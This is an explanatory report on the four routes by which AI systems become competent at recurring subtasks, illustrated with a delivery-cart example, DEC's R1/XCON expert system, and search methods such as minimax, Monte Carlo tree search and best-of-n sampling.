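# How AI systems become competent at recurring subtasks: hand design, search, imitation and prediction

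## Recurring subtasks and the four routes to competence

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of their work through recurring subtasks. A bookkeeping program adds numbers, a navigation program finds routes, and a warehouse robot picks things up. A subtask is part of a larger task and has its own inputs, outputs and test of success. It is recurring if a system has to do it many times, within one task or across many. Systems become good at recurring subtasks in four ways. Engineers write the method down as a program; a computer tries many candidate answers or behaviours and keeps those that score well; a system copies an agent that can already do the subtask; or the skill develops as a by-product of training a model to predict large amounts of data.

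### Three subtasks and some terms

Addition takes two numbers and returns one, and anyone can check the result by hand. Route-finding takes a map, a start and a destination and returns a list of moves. The list is correct if it leads to the destination without going through a wall, and a stricter test would also require that no shorter list exists. Grasping takes camera images and the positions of a robot's joints and returns motor commands. It succeeds if the object is still in the gripper after the arm lifts it. These tasks differ in how fully people can explain how to do them. Schoolchildren learn a complete procedure for addition. Nobody has a comparable written procedure for picking an arbitrary object off a cluttered table, although almost everyone can do it and can easily see whether a robot has done it.

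Research on language-model agents uses much the same definition. In these programs, a language model (a model that has learned to predict text) chooses actions such as calls to other software. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a framework for testing such agents, defines a task by a description in ordinary words, a starting state, a set of tools and a check that compares the final state with the starting state and returns 1 or 0. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (2026) builds a library of subtasks by extracting named subroutines from an agent's past runs that ended in a right answer. Each subroutine has a fixed kind of input and output. For example, one could take in a detective story and a suspect, and return an assessment of the evidence. The method checks only the final answer of each run, so a subroutine can come from a run that reached the right answer despite a bad step.

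A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which an agent observes its environment, feeds what it knows into its policy, acts on the output and observes again. The policy may be ten lines of code or billions of learned numbers. To choose between policies, search or training ranks them by a measure called the objective. Murphy's objective is the expected sum of rewards, where a reward is the number assigned to an action in a given situation.

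Competence means how often, and over what range of conditions, a system does a subtask correctly. An adding program that is right 99.9% of the time on three-digit numbers but fails on twelve-digit ones has a narrow competence. Similarly, a gripper that learned on dry cardboard boxes may drop wet glass bottles. Engineers call this distribution shift, which means that the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training or design.

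### Why recurrence matters

Suppose a system does a subtask correctly with probability p, independently each time. If a larger task requires doing the subtask n times, and every attempt must be correct, the chance of getting the whole task right is pⁿ.

| Success per use | 10 uses | 100 uses | 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

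A system with a 99% success rate will more likely than not make at least one error in a hundred uses. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that if each use succeeds with probability p, the chance of having made no errors falls to s after about ln s / ln p uses. At 99% per use, that chance drops below one half at the 69th use, a figure that Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, offer only as a baseline. At 99.99%, a gain of less than one percentage point, it takes about 6,930 uses, a hundred times as many.

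Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to measurements by METR, an organisation that compares how often AI agents complete tasks with how long people need for them. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

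The formula assumes that p stays constant, that uses are independent and that the system never repairs an error. Real systems violate all three assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant success rate would have to be below about 95.5% to produce that result, so accuracy on the first step was a poor guide to accuracy on later ones.

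The researchers then altered the models' record of their own earlier answers. Even when every answer in the record was correct, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, and it fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. The inserted errors did not reduce the accuracy of models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models also completed many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5, the strongest model in the 2025 comparison, completed over 2,100. Errors that lead to more errors cannot lower pⁿ, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake, because the first error already rules out a perfect run. They do harm when the system has a chance to correct its mistakes.

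The chance to repair errors matters a lot. Wang and colleagues use invented rates to model a run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error if there isn't one already, and a 5% chance of ending the run if there is. An agent that never repairs errors has about a 10% chance of still running after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, that rises to about 60%. They also cite a coding agent whose edits eventually worked 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though part of that gap may be because hard edits fail repeatedly.

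Errors can also cluster. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' errors are positively correlated across steps and concludes that long tasks turn out exponentially worse than they would if errors were independent. Correlation alone doesn't imply this. If a system is right in 99% of uses and all its errors fall in one run in a hundred, 99% of its hundred-use runs are error-free, compared with 37% if errors were independent. A 99% average can also make a system look more reliable than it is. If ninety-nine subtasks never fail and the hundredth always does, no run that needs all of them succeeds. *LEAD* (2026) describes this bottleneck in long puzzles, where a model that is consistently wrong on a single step cannot finish, even with a majority vote over many attempts.

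How an AI agent's failure rate changes during a task is still unsettled. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the claim that the rate is constant, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which it fell over the task for every model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that a curve of success against task length cannot show such a fall, because it pools tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant success rate of 99% per step and the other half 90%. Average success is then 63% at ten steps. A single constant rate would predict 39% at twenty steps (63% squared), but the true average is 47%, so the pooled curve suggests a falling failure rate even though the rate is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the information that the pooled curve lacks. Zhao's estimates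 from METR's runs count against a falling rate for the five frontier models in an older data release, while in a newer one the answer depends on how METR arrived at its human completion times. All of this rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

The uncertainty is large for short tasks at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time. So pⁿ is useful for showing how much reliability a long task requires, but much less useful for predicting how a particular agent will perform.

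### Where the information comes from

A system that does a job well must have got information about the job from somewhere, and the four routes differ in where.

In hand design, the information comes from an engineer's understanding. Cotra points out in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* that programming a computer to play noughts and crosses requires knowing in detail how to play it. An old opinion piece from the Foresight Institute held that programmers can, with enough effort, get a machine to handle any particular well-specified task, meaning roughly one whose concepts they can all lay out in advance. Addition easily meets that condition, but grasping objects may not, and "enough effort" could mean many years of work.

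Search gets its information from scores on attempts. Cotra's example is a program that lists every possible strategy for noughts and crosses, plays them all against each other and keeps the one that wins most often. The programmer may be a poor player but must define what counts as a candidate and how to score it. According to the Foresight Institute piece, a limitation of this route is that a well-prepared search can invent one fairly sophisticated concept but needs a new set-up to invent the next.

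In imitation, a system learns from the recorded actions of a capable agent, called the demonstrator, which may be a person, a program or another model. Training a policy to reproduce those actions is called behaviour cloning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training language models, points out that copying can pass on only what somebody can demonstrate, so it can't teach a skill that people can judge but not perform.

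Prediction draws on regularities in data that nobody collected to teach the subtask. A large body of text contains many sums, most of them presumably right, and a model that must predict what follows "17 + 25 =" will be more accurate if it can add. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, consists of this kind of prediction.

Cotra uses "search" for machine learning in general, because all training is a search through possible programs for one that scores well. That includes training on the question "what would a human do?". To separate the four routes, this report uses the word more narrowly, for training in which the score measures how well an attempt did the job. Training scored on resemblance to recorded behaviour counts as imitation. Two other training signals on Cotra's list, what a human would approve of and what actually works, count as search in this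 narrower sense.

Imitation and text prediction can share one loss function, the number that training tries to make small. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) writes it as

Loss = −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ is everything up to position t in the data, aₜ is what came next, and π is the probability that the model had given to it. A model that gave the right continuation a probability of one half pays 0.69 at that position, and one that gave it 1% pays 4.6. (A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Nothing in the formula depends on whether aₜ is the next word of a web page or the next move of an expert driver. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* accordingly treats pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which is later training on chosen examples,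 as the same operation. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (2025) models fine-tuning as a special case of behaviour cloning.

The difference lies in how people chose the data. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes pretraining on large-scale collections of text and fine-tuning on a curated set of prompts with the desired responses. A thousand worked sums that a teacher has checked are demonstrations of addition. A million web pages with sums in them, along with prices, dates and mistakes, are just data. In imitation someone picked the examples because they show the subtask done well, and in prediction no one did. (Some researchers would still call text prediction a form of imitation, since people wrote the text.)

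### A delivery cart

A small example for comparing the routes is a delivery cart that must reach a door ten moves away on a floor of 20 by 20 squares. At each step it can go one square north, south, east or west. The recurring subtask is choosing the next move. Its inputs are the positions of the cart and the door, and its output is one of the four directions. A good choice brings the cart closer to the door. One delivery uses the subtask ten times.

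With hand design, an engineer writes a rule that compares the cart's position with the door's and sends the cart in a direction that shortens the distance. With search, a computer tries different moves, either on a map or by letting the cart drive, and keeps the moves that get it to the door. With imitation, a person drives the cart to the door repeatedly, and training fits a policy to the recorded moves. With prediction, a model learns to continue the logs of many vehicles, with both good and bad drivers, and then continues a log that begins with this cart on its way to this door.

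### Searching now or searching earlier

The cart's computer can search for a route at the moment of each delivery, looking ahead through possible moves before making one, or it can search beforehand, during training, and store the result as a policy that chooses moves immediately. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these decision-time and background planning, at least where the agent has a model of its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the same distinction from Sutton and Barto's textbook. *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes more broadly between a direct optimiser, which computes an answer when it is needed, and an amortised one, which applies a mapping it learned earlier.

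A reader's comment under that post describes two ways to use a program that scores a language model's answers. One is to have the model write many answers to each question and keep the best. The other is to train the model against the scores until its first answer is usually good. The first method repeats the search for every question, while the second does the searching during training, before the model is put to use. For a subtask that recurs a million times, this makes a considerable difference in total computation.

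Most present systems mix routes. Cotra describes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a learned model that proposes moves and a hand-written search that improves on them. She describes most self-driving cars as learned vision combined with other algorithms for route planning and steering. Mixing routes is sometimes necessary. The agent in *What Broke & Why* had to copy examples before it could be trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, because until then none of its output was well-formed enough to grade.

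In other cases, one route mainly reduces the work needed in another. *Encore* (2026) has an agent write control programs for robot manipulation, try them out and revise them. On 30 tasks with reworded instructions, the agent's first program had some success on 18 when it had demonstrations to draw on, and on one when it had none. Revision nearly closed the gap, with 1,435 successes in 1,500 final trials with demonstrations and 1,409 without. One exception was a task that asked for the bottom drawer, when the demonstrations showed only the middle one, pulled downward as well as outward. The robot opened the correct drawer in all 50 trials with the demonstrations and in none without them.

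## Writing the competence by hand

The delivery cart's rule takes an engineer a few minutes to write. The cart goes east if the door is to its east and west if the door is to its west. If the door is directly north or south, the cart goes that way, and it stops when it is at the door. Starting six columns west and four rows south of the door, the cart arrives in ten moves, six east and then four north. The engineer needs no data or training run, and anyone who reads the rule can predict every move.

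Larger jobs take more steps. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's insider account of artificial intelligence at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, lists five for building an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a narrow job. The steps are to recognise a problem, define the task, choose how to represent the knowledge, move that knowledge from the experts into the program, and maintain the result. The middle steps overlap because talking to experts changes the engineers' idea of the task. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the most expensive step.

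### How the cart's rule fails

Suppose the door moves. If the engineer stored its position only at the start, the cart parks at the wrong square. Reading the door's position before every move fixes this as long as the door is slower than the cart. If the door shifts one square further away after every second move, the cart arrives on the 19th move instead of the 10th. If the door shifts after every move, the cart gets no closer until the door reaches the edge of the floor.

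Wrong information causes other failures. If the cart's position reading is one square too far west, the cart stops one square east of the door. If the cart follows a map that shows an opening someone has since bricked up, it pushes against the bricks. Nothing it observes changes, so the rule keeps giving the same command.

The engineer can add special cases. The rule "If the door is east and a wall blocks the way east, go north" gets the cart around the end of a short wall, but not out of a pocket with walls to the north, east and south. There the cart ends up in the north-east corner, and another rule has to send it one square west. From that square the way east is free and the door is still to the east, so the cart goes back into the corner. It moves back and forth between the two squares until its battery runs out. To escape, it needs a memory of where it has been, or a correct map to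 plan a route before moving.

### Match, select and act

Special cases also mean that two rules can apply at once. McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, describes how OPS, a family of programming languages from Carnegie Mellon University, deals with this. An OPS program consists of IF-THEN rules and a working memory, which is a list of facts about the current situation. An interpreter, the software that runs the rules, repeats a cycle of three steps:

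1. Match: compare the conditions of every rule with the working memory and find the rules whose conditions all hold.
2. Select: choose one of them.
3. Act: carry out its THEN part, which changes the working memory, so that different rules match on the next cycle.

For the cart, the working memory might contain "the door is east" and "there is a wall to the east". Both the basic rule (go east) and the special case (go north) match. When one rule matches all the facts another matches and more, OPS chooses the more specific rule, on the assumption that its author wrote it for that situation. It therefore chooses "go north". The cart moves, the program updates its facts, and the cycle starts again.

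In an ordinary program the engineer decides the order in which instructions run, but in OPS the order depends on the facts, so an engineer can add a rule without finding the right place for it. However, OPS can also select the new rule over others in situations its author never thought about.

### Feedback controllers

The cart's rule produces the command "east", but a motor needs a voltage. Engineers usually handle this part of the job with an equation. The most common is the PID controller, which takes its name from its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

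u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, the desired speed minus the measured speed, and u is the command to the motor. The engineer chooses the constants Kp, Ki and Kd, and the controller recalculates u many times a second.

Say the cart should travel at 1 metre per second and needs a command of 0.2 to overcome friction. With Kp = 2 and the other constants at zero, it settles at 0.9 metres per second, because it takes an error of 0.1 to produce a command of 0.2. A larger Kp narrows the gap, but if Kp is too large, the cart overshoots and its speed swings up and down. The integral term adds up past errors, so it grows while the cart is too slow and levels off when it supplies the whole 0.2 and the error is zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which damps the swings but also amplifies noise in the speed measurement.

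The engineer doesn't have to know the friction in advance. If the cart rolls onto a carpet, the error grows and the command grows with it, so feedback handles surprises much better than a fixed list of commands does. But the command can also grow too large. If an obstacle holds the cart still for ten seconds, the error stays at 1, and with Ki = 0.5 the integral term climbs to 5, which is 25 times what the cart needs. When someone removes the obstacle, the cart lurches forward. Engineers prevent this by capping the sum. Walking robots need more elaborate controllers, but those also compare a desired motion with a measured one.

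### R1 at Digital Equipment

Digital let customers choose the parts of their VAX-11 computers so freely that most orders were one of a kind. Somebody had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and plan how the 90 or so components would fit together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three attempts to automate the job with conventional programming had failed. The fourth attempt used McDermott's rule system R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

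McDermott started with two manuals and the help of a Digital engineer who had already divided the job into subtasks. After about three months of work, he had a 250-rule prototype that could configure simple orders. One of its rules has eight conditions. Roughly, if the program is placing modules in a cabinet, has picked a certain kind of terminal interface, has found enough free slots for it, and hasn't yet given it space on a panel, then the program checks the panel space.

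To find out what was missing, McDermott ran more orders through R1 and showed the results to experts, who pointed out mistakes. Discussing one mistake usually produced several rules, because it reminded the expert of related matters. McDermott had guessed that the prototype contained half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules, and the prototype had contained only a third of that number. The special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

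Digital then tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts found 12 mistakes, all but two in details that human configurers didn't work out at all. The team fixed the errors after each batch of ten orders, so the test was also further development. Digital expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. Instead, between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in typing in the order, and confusion by the person reporting. If each group made up a fifth, R1's own rules and data were at fault in about a quarter of orders; the 50 test orders had been too few to reveal the rarer combinations.

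Bobrow and colleagues report that by 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of VAX-11 orders. That figure measures coverage, and the configured orders may still contain mistakes. Other accounts put the program's accuracy at 95 to 98%. A course text from the University of Auckland repeats Digital's claim that XCON saved around US$40 million a year, while other accounts give $25 million. Even the lower figure would have paid for the project many times over, since development after the prototype had taken over 50 person-years, and $25 million is about half a million dollars for each of them.

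R1 continued to need substantial work as it matured. In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 people to look after it, and the group's programmers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS. Bobrow and colleagues break down the rules that engineers added to the original system. Nearly 40% made major refinements to what R1 already did, about 10% made minor ones, 35% covered new types of computer, and 15% extended the job to things like cables and floor layout. Products also kept changing. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of R1's product knowledge changed every year. If the rules changed at the same rate, a system with 6,000 of them would need roughly 50 changes a week.

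| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| Later | up to 6,000 | Wright and colleagues |

When McDermott expanded the R1 prototype, the list of supported components for the VAX-11/780 had 420 entries, and an engineer could work through all of them in about three months. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, took the same approach to common sense, for which nobody has such a list. Its staff wrote everyday facts as statements in formal logic, hoping that the system would eventually have enough of them to learn the rest by reading. Decades of work produced a huge collection of statements and some commercial uses, but Cyc never reached that point.

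### Reading and proving

Because people wrote the cart's rule, they can reason about it. Let D be the number of columns plus the number of rows between the cart and the door. Each move reduces D by one, and the cart stops when D is zero, so on an open floor it always reaches the door in exactly D moves. An engineer would need 160,000 runs to establish this by trial on a floor of 400 squares, one for every combination of starting square and door square. The short proof covers all of these cases and also holds for larger floors.

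The proof holds only if the position readings are right, the motors carry out each command, the door stays where it is, and nothing is in the way. In each case of failure described earlier, one of these assumptions was false, so none of the failures shows a flaw in the proof.

The best-known proof about a substantial piece of software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do with memory and the processor. The developers of seL4 proved, in a form a computer could check, that its code does what a mathematical specification requires. The kernel is small, but the proof is many times longer than the code and took a team years. The original proof also assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates the code into machine instructions) and some low-level code worked correctly.

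A proof is also only as good as the specification. One of the main reasons for building R1 was to complete orders with missing parts. In July 1980 a manager at an assembly plant complained about this feature. The plant assembled what it could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so a plan that included the extra parts was no use. R1 was doing exactly what its designers intended, so a proof that it met its specification would have proved that it did something the plant didn't want.

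A program with thousands of rules is also hard to read. McDermott observed that adding knowledge bit by bit makes a program convoluted, and he and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting R1 in a cleaner form. Wright and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in a program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T. They stated the facts about each product separately from the procedure for using them. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots for two kinds of circuit pack, so the number of line packs can be at most seven minus the number of monitoring packs. The program could use such statements to generate a configuration or check one that a customer had drawn up, and it could detect contradictions between the statements. To make this possible, the engineers accepted a restricted language that lacked "not" and a full version of "or". This approach did not prove the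 program correct, but product experts could read and correct the statements.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that building human knowledge into AI systems is a mistake in the long run. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but not by much during a single research project, so the quickest way for researchers to improve a program is to add what experts know. The gains then level off, and general methods that can use more computation, which for Sutton means search and learning, overtake the hand-built ones. He says this happened in chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and in Go about 20 years later. His other examples are speech recognition, where statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer vision, where learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

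The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that the human work has only moved. People still design the networks, choose the training procedure, and collect and label the examples. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at every position in an image, so that it can detect an object wherever it appears. Suppose a layer of such a network turns an image of 100 by 100 pixels into another of the same size. It would need 100 million weights if every pair of input and output pixels had its own, but it needs only nine if every position shares one patch of three by three pixels. Engineers designed the network this way because they knew that moving an object within an image doesn't change what the object is.

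Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems keep. He wants people to build in methods for discovering things, not the discoveries themselves. So both men accept some built-in structure and disagree mainly about how much. Evidence since then has somewhat favored Sutton. Some later image networks do without convolution and learn how patches of the picture relate. With enough training data they match or beat convolutional networks, although engineers still chose the patches.

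Brooks also objects that progress in chips is slowing, that most universities cannot afford to train on huge data sets, and that a self-driving car's computers draw about 2,500 watts while a human brain runs on 20. These limits are a good reason to use hand-written methods in a small robot, but a weaker argument against Sutton's historical claim, because an organisation with enough money can buy more chips even if chips improve slowly.

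Both essays are mostly about perception and games, where the facts are already there for a system to discover, but configuring computers is different. Wright and colleagues report that some of AT&T's compatibility rules had nothing to do with how the equipment worked. The marketing department had imposed them, or they made products easier to order. A system couldn't discover such a rule by analyzing the hardware, however much computation it used, and a new product has no past orders to learn from. Somebody has to tell the system, whether in a rule, a document or a set of examples. Brooks gives a similar example from tax law in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. He asks whether enthusiasts for learning would want their taxes calculated by a spreadsheet or by a network trained on millions of spreadsheets. They would surely choose the spreadsheet. When people have decided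 exactly what the right answer is, a short program can apply their decision exactly, while a network that learned from examples may only come close.

### Programs in weights and programs from models

An engineer can also write a program directly into a neural network's weights, without training it. Many networks consist largely of units that output either zero or their input, whichever is greater. Let d be the door's column minus the cart's column. Two such units can calculate

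max(0, d) − max(0, d − 1)

When d is a whole number, this is 1 if the door is to the east and 0 otherwise, so the network can use it as its "go east" signal. If the cart stops between columns and d is 0.5, the signal is also 0.5, a case the designer hadn't planned for.

RASP and Tracr make this practical for longer programs. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Tracr is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Researchers already know how the resulting networks work, so they can use them to check tools meant to explain how a network works. Somebody must still know the procedure well enough to write it down, so RASP and Tracr don't provide a new source of competence.

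A language model can take over writing the cart's rule. Ordinary software then runs the rule, so the model doesn't have to choose each move itself. Suppose writing and testing the rule takes as much compute as 200 direct decisions, and running it takes almost none. At ten moves per delivery, the program has saved as much compute as it took to write and test after 20 deliveries. In general, if writing and testing the program takes W units of compute, a direct decision takes c and one run of the program takes r, the program uses less compute overall after W / (c − r) runs.

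It also changes the pattern of errors. A model that gets 99% of moves right makes at least one mistake in about one delivery in ten, and nobody can predict which. A fixed program normally produces the same output for the same input, so it tends to handle a given situation correctly every time or never. The robot programs in *Encore* behaved like this on the task with the bottom drawer. Consistent errors are easier to find and fix, but trying again doesn't help until someone fixes them.

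The same experiment suggests that most of the reliability comes from testing, because without demonstrations nearly all of the agent's first programs failed and most of its revised ones worked. Running and revising programs is a search in which the model supplies the candidates. It requires a trustworthy test of success and enough cases to run it on. A program that fails on 2% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing 50 randomly chosen tests, so a model's code could easily do well in validation and then have problems in use, as R1 did on the factory floor.

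Cheaper programming would have helped Digital with a system that needed dozens of changes a week, but typing in the rules was only part of the work. Digital's component data had no single source, and much of it wasn't machine-readable. The experts insisted that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two of the subtasks, but they had left things out. Much of what they knew came out only when they saw R1 make a mistake.

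## Searching for an answer at the time of use

The hand-written rule for the delivery cart got stuck in a pocket between three walls because it chose each move without looking ahead. A search can find the way out. It needs a generator that proposes candidates, a model that predicts what follows from each, and a score that ranks the results. For the cart, the candidates are sequences of moves. The model is a map and the rule that "east" adds one to the column number. The score is the number of moves a sequence takes to reach the door, and lower is better.

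The simplest generator lists every sequence. With four directions and ten moves, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences. If the door is six columns east and four rows north, only 210 of them end at the door, one for each way of ordering six moves east and four moves north.

Most of this work is repetition. Going east then north leads to the same square as going north then east, and the cart's options from that square don't depend on how it got there. So the program can keep a list of the squares it has reached and drop any sequence that leads to a square already on the list. It starts with the cart's square, adds every square one move away, then every square two moves away, and so on. It never handles more than 400 squares. Because it reaches them in order of distance, the first route it finds to the door is as short as any. The same procedure gets the cart out of the pocket if the map shows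 the walls.

This method works because the cart can be in only 400 situations. If the cart carries ten parcels for different doors, the program must also track which parcels are still on board. That makes 400 × 2¹⁰ = 409,600 situations. With 30 parcels, there are about 430 billion.

### Minimax and alpha–beta pruning

In a two-player game, an opponent chooses every other move and wants the opposite result. Minimax handles this in four steps:

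1. List the program's possible moves, the opponent's replies, the program's answers to those, and so on down to a fixed depth.
2. Score every position at the bottom from the program's point of view.
3. Work back up. Where the opponent is to move, a position gets the lowest score among the positions that can follow it. Where the program is to move, it gets the highest.
4. Play the move with the highest score.

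Suppose the program can play A or B. The opponent's two replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B leads to a position worth 2. B can't be worth more than 2, whatever the other replies lead to, so the program can skip them.

Alpha–beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The program keeps two numbers, alpha and beta. Alpha is the score it can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program abandons a branch once that branch can no longer produce a score between the two. The final score is the same as with full minimax.

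How much work alpha–beta saves depends on the order in which it examines moves. With b moves in each position and a depth of d, minimax scores about b^d positions. Alpha–beta scores about b^(d/2) if it always examines the best move first, and saves nothing with the worst possible ordering. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, means scoring about 30⁶ = 729 million positions with minimax, but only tens of thousands with perfectly ordered alpha–beta. With perfect ordering, alpha–beta can therefore search about twice as deep as minimax for the same effort.

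The result also depends on how the program scores the positions where its search stops. If a program only counts pieces and stops right after its queen takes a defended pawn, it counts the pawn it won but not the queen it loses on the next move. Chess programs avoid this by continuing the search until no important captures are left.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody has managed to write a good scoring rule for it by hand. Even perfect pruning would leave at least 250³, or about 16 million, positions at a depth of six. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom named in 2006, instead spends most of its effort on the moves that look promising. It builds its tree over many rounds, each with the four phases that *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of the method's uses, describes:

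1. Selection: start at the current position and follow moves through the tree, using a rule that balances good results so far against lack of information.
2. Expansion: on reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, add it.
3. Evaluation: estimate how good the new position is. Early programs played the game out with random moves, while later ones use a neural network's estimate.
4. Backup: add the estimate to the running totals of every move on the path.

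The usual selection rule is PUCT. According to *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024), AlphaGo and its successors AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero all use it. In position s, the search follows the move a that has the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of all earlier rounds that took move a from position s. P(s, a) is the probability that a trained network assigns to the move before any search. N(s) is the number of rounds that have passed through the position, and N(s, a) is the number that then took move a. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. The second part of the formula is a bonus that is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability, and each move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often.

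Here is an example with 100 earlier rounds, c = 1.5, and results between 0 (a loss) and 1 (a win):

| Move | P | Rounds | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.3 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The next round goes to B, although A has the better average. If B's average stays at 0.50, B gets about a dozen more rounds before A overtakes it. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most rounds, as *AlphaViT* (2024) describes for AlphaZero. One lucky round can give a move a high average but not a high count.

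An older rule, UCT, has no P. Its bonus is c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)), which is infinite for an untried move, so UCT tries every move at least once. PUCT can leave moves with a low P untried, which saves effort but can make it miss a good move. Suppose the network gives a winning move a probability of 0.1%, the program counts untried moves as losses, and A's average stays at 0.55. The search then needs about 135,000 rounds before it tries the winning move.

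### Sampling and checking

A language model can generate candidates by answering the same question several times, since programs normally pick its words with some randomness. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one right answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 5%, that is 40% for 10 tries, 92% for 50 and 99.4% for 100.

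*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair. One model repaired 15.9% of them with a single try and 56% with 250 tries. If every fault had had a 15.9% chance of being repaired on each try, 250 tries would have repaired practically all of them, so the faults must have differed a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 30% chance per try of solving half of all problems, and a 0.1% chance per try of solving the other half. It would solve 15% of the problems on average with one try, but only 61% with 250 tries, because most of the hard half would still be unsolved. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) confirms the pattern on mathematical problems. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the average over many problems improves much more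 slowly because a few of them have a tiny chance of being solved on any one try.

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the k answers is right, but a right answer still has to be identified. Picking one at random brings the success rate back down to p. A majority vote works if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, which is often untrue of hard problems. A verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, is the most useful aid.

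Verifiers make mistakes too. Say a verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer that passes. With p = 5%, 72% of the returned answers are right. With p = 1%, only 34% are, and further tries don't change these shares. On a problem the model can't solve at all, the chance of returning a wrong answer rises from 18% after 10 tries to 87% after 100. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this problem on two sets of programming tasks with incomplete tests. Weaker models' passing answers were also wrong more often, so no number of tries would let these models match a sufficiently strong model's first answer. When the study counted wrong answers against the system, the best number of tries was often below 10.

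In mathematics, a checker that only compares final answers accepts a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic marking and marking by hand that persisted however many samples the model drew and was wider on harder problems.

### Choosing the best of n

Many jobs have a score instead of a pass-or-fail test, often from another model that has learned to predict what people prefer. The system generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Choosing this way amplifies any error in the score, because an answer can rank first by being good or by being overrated.

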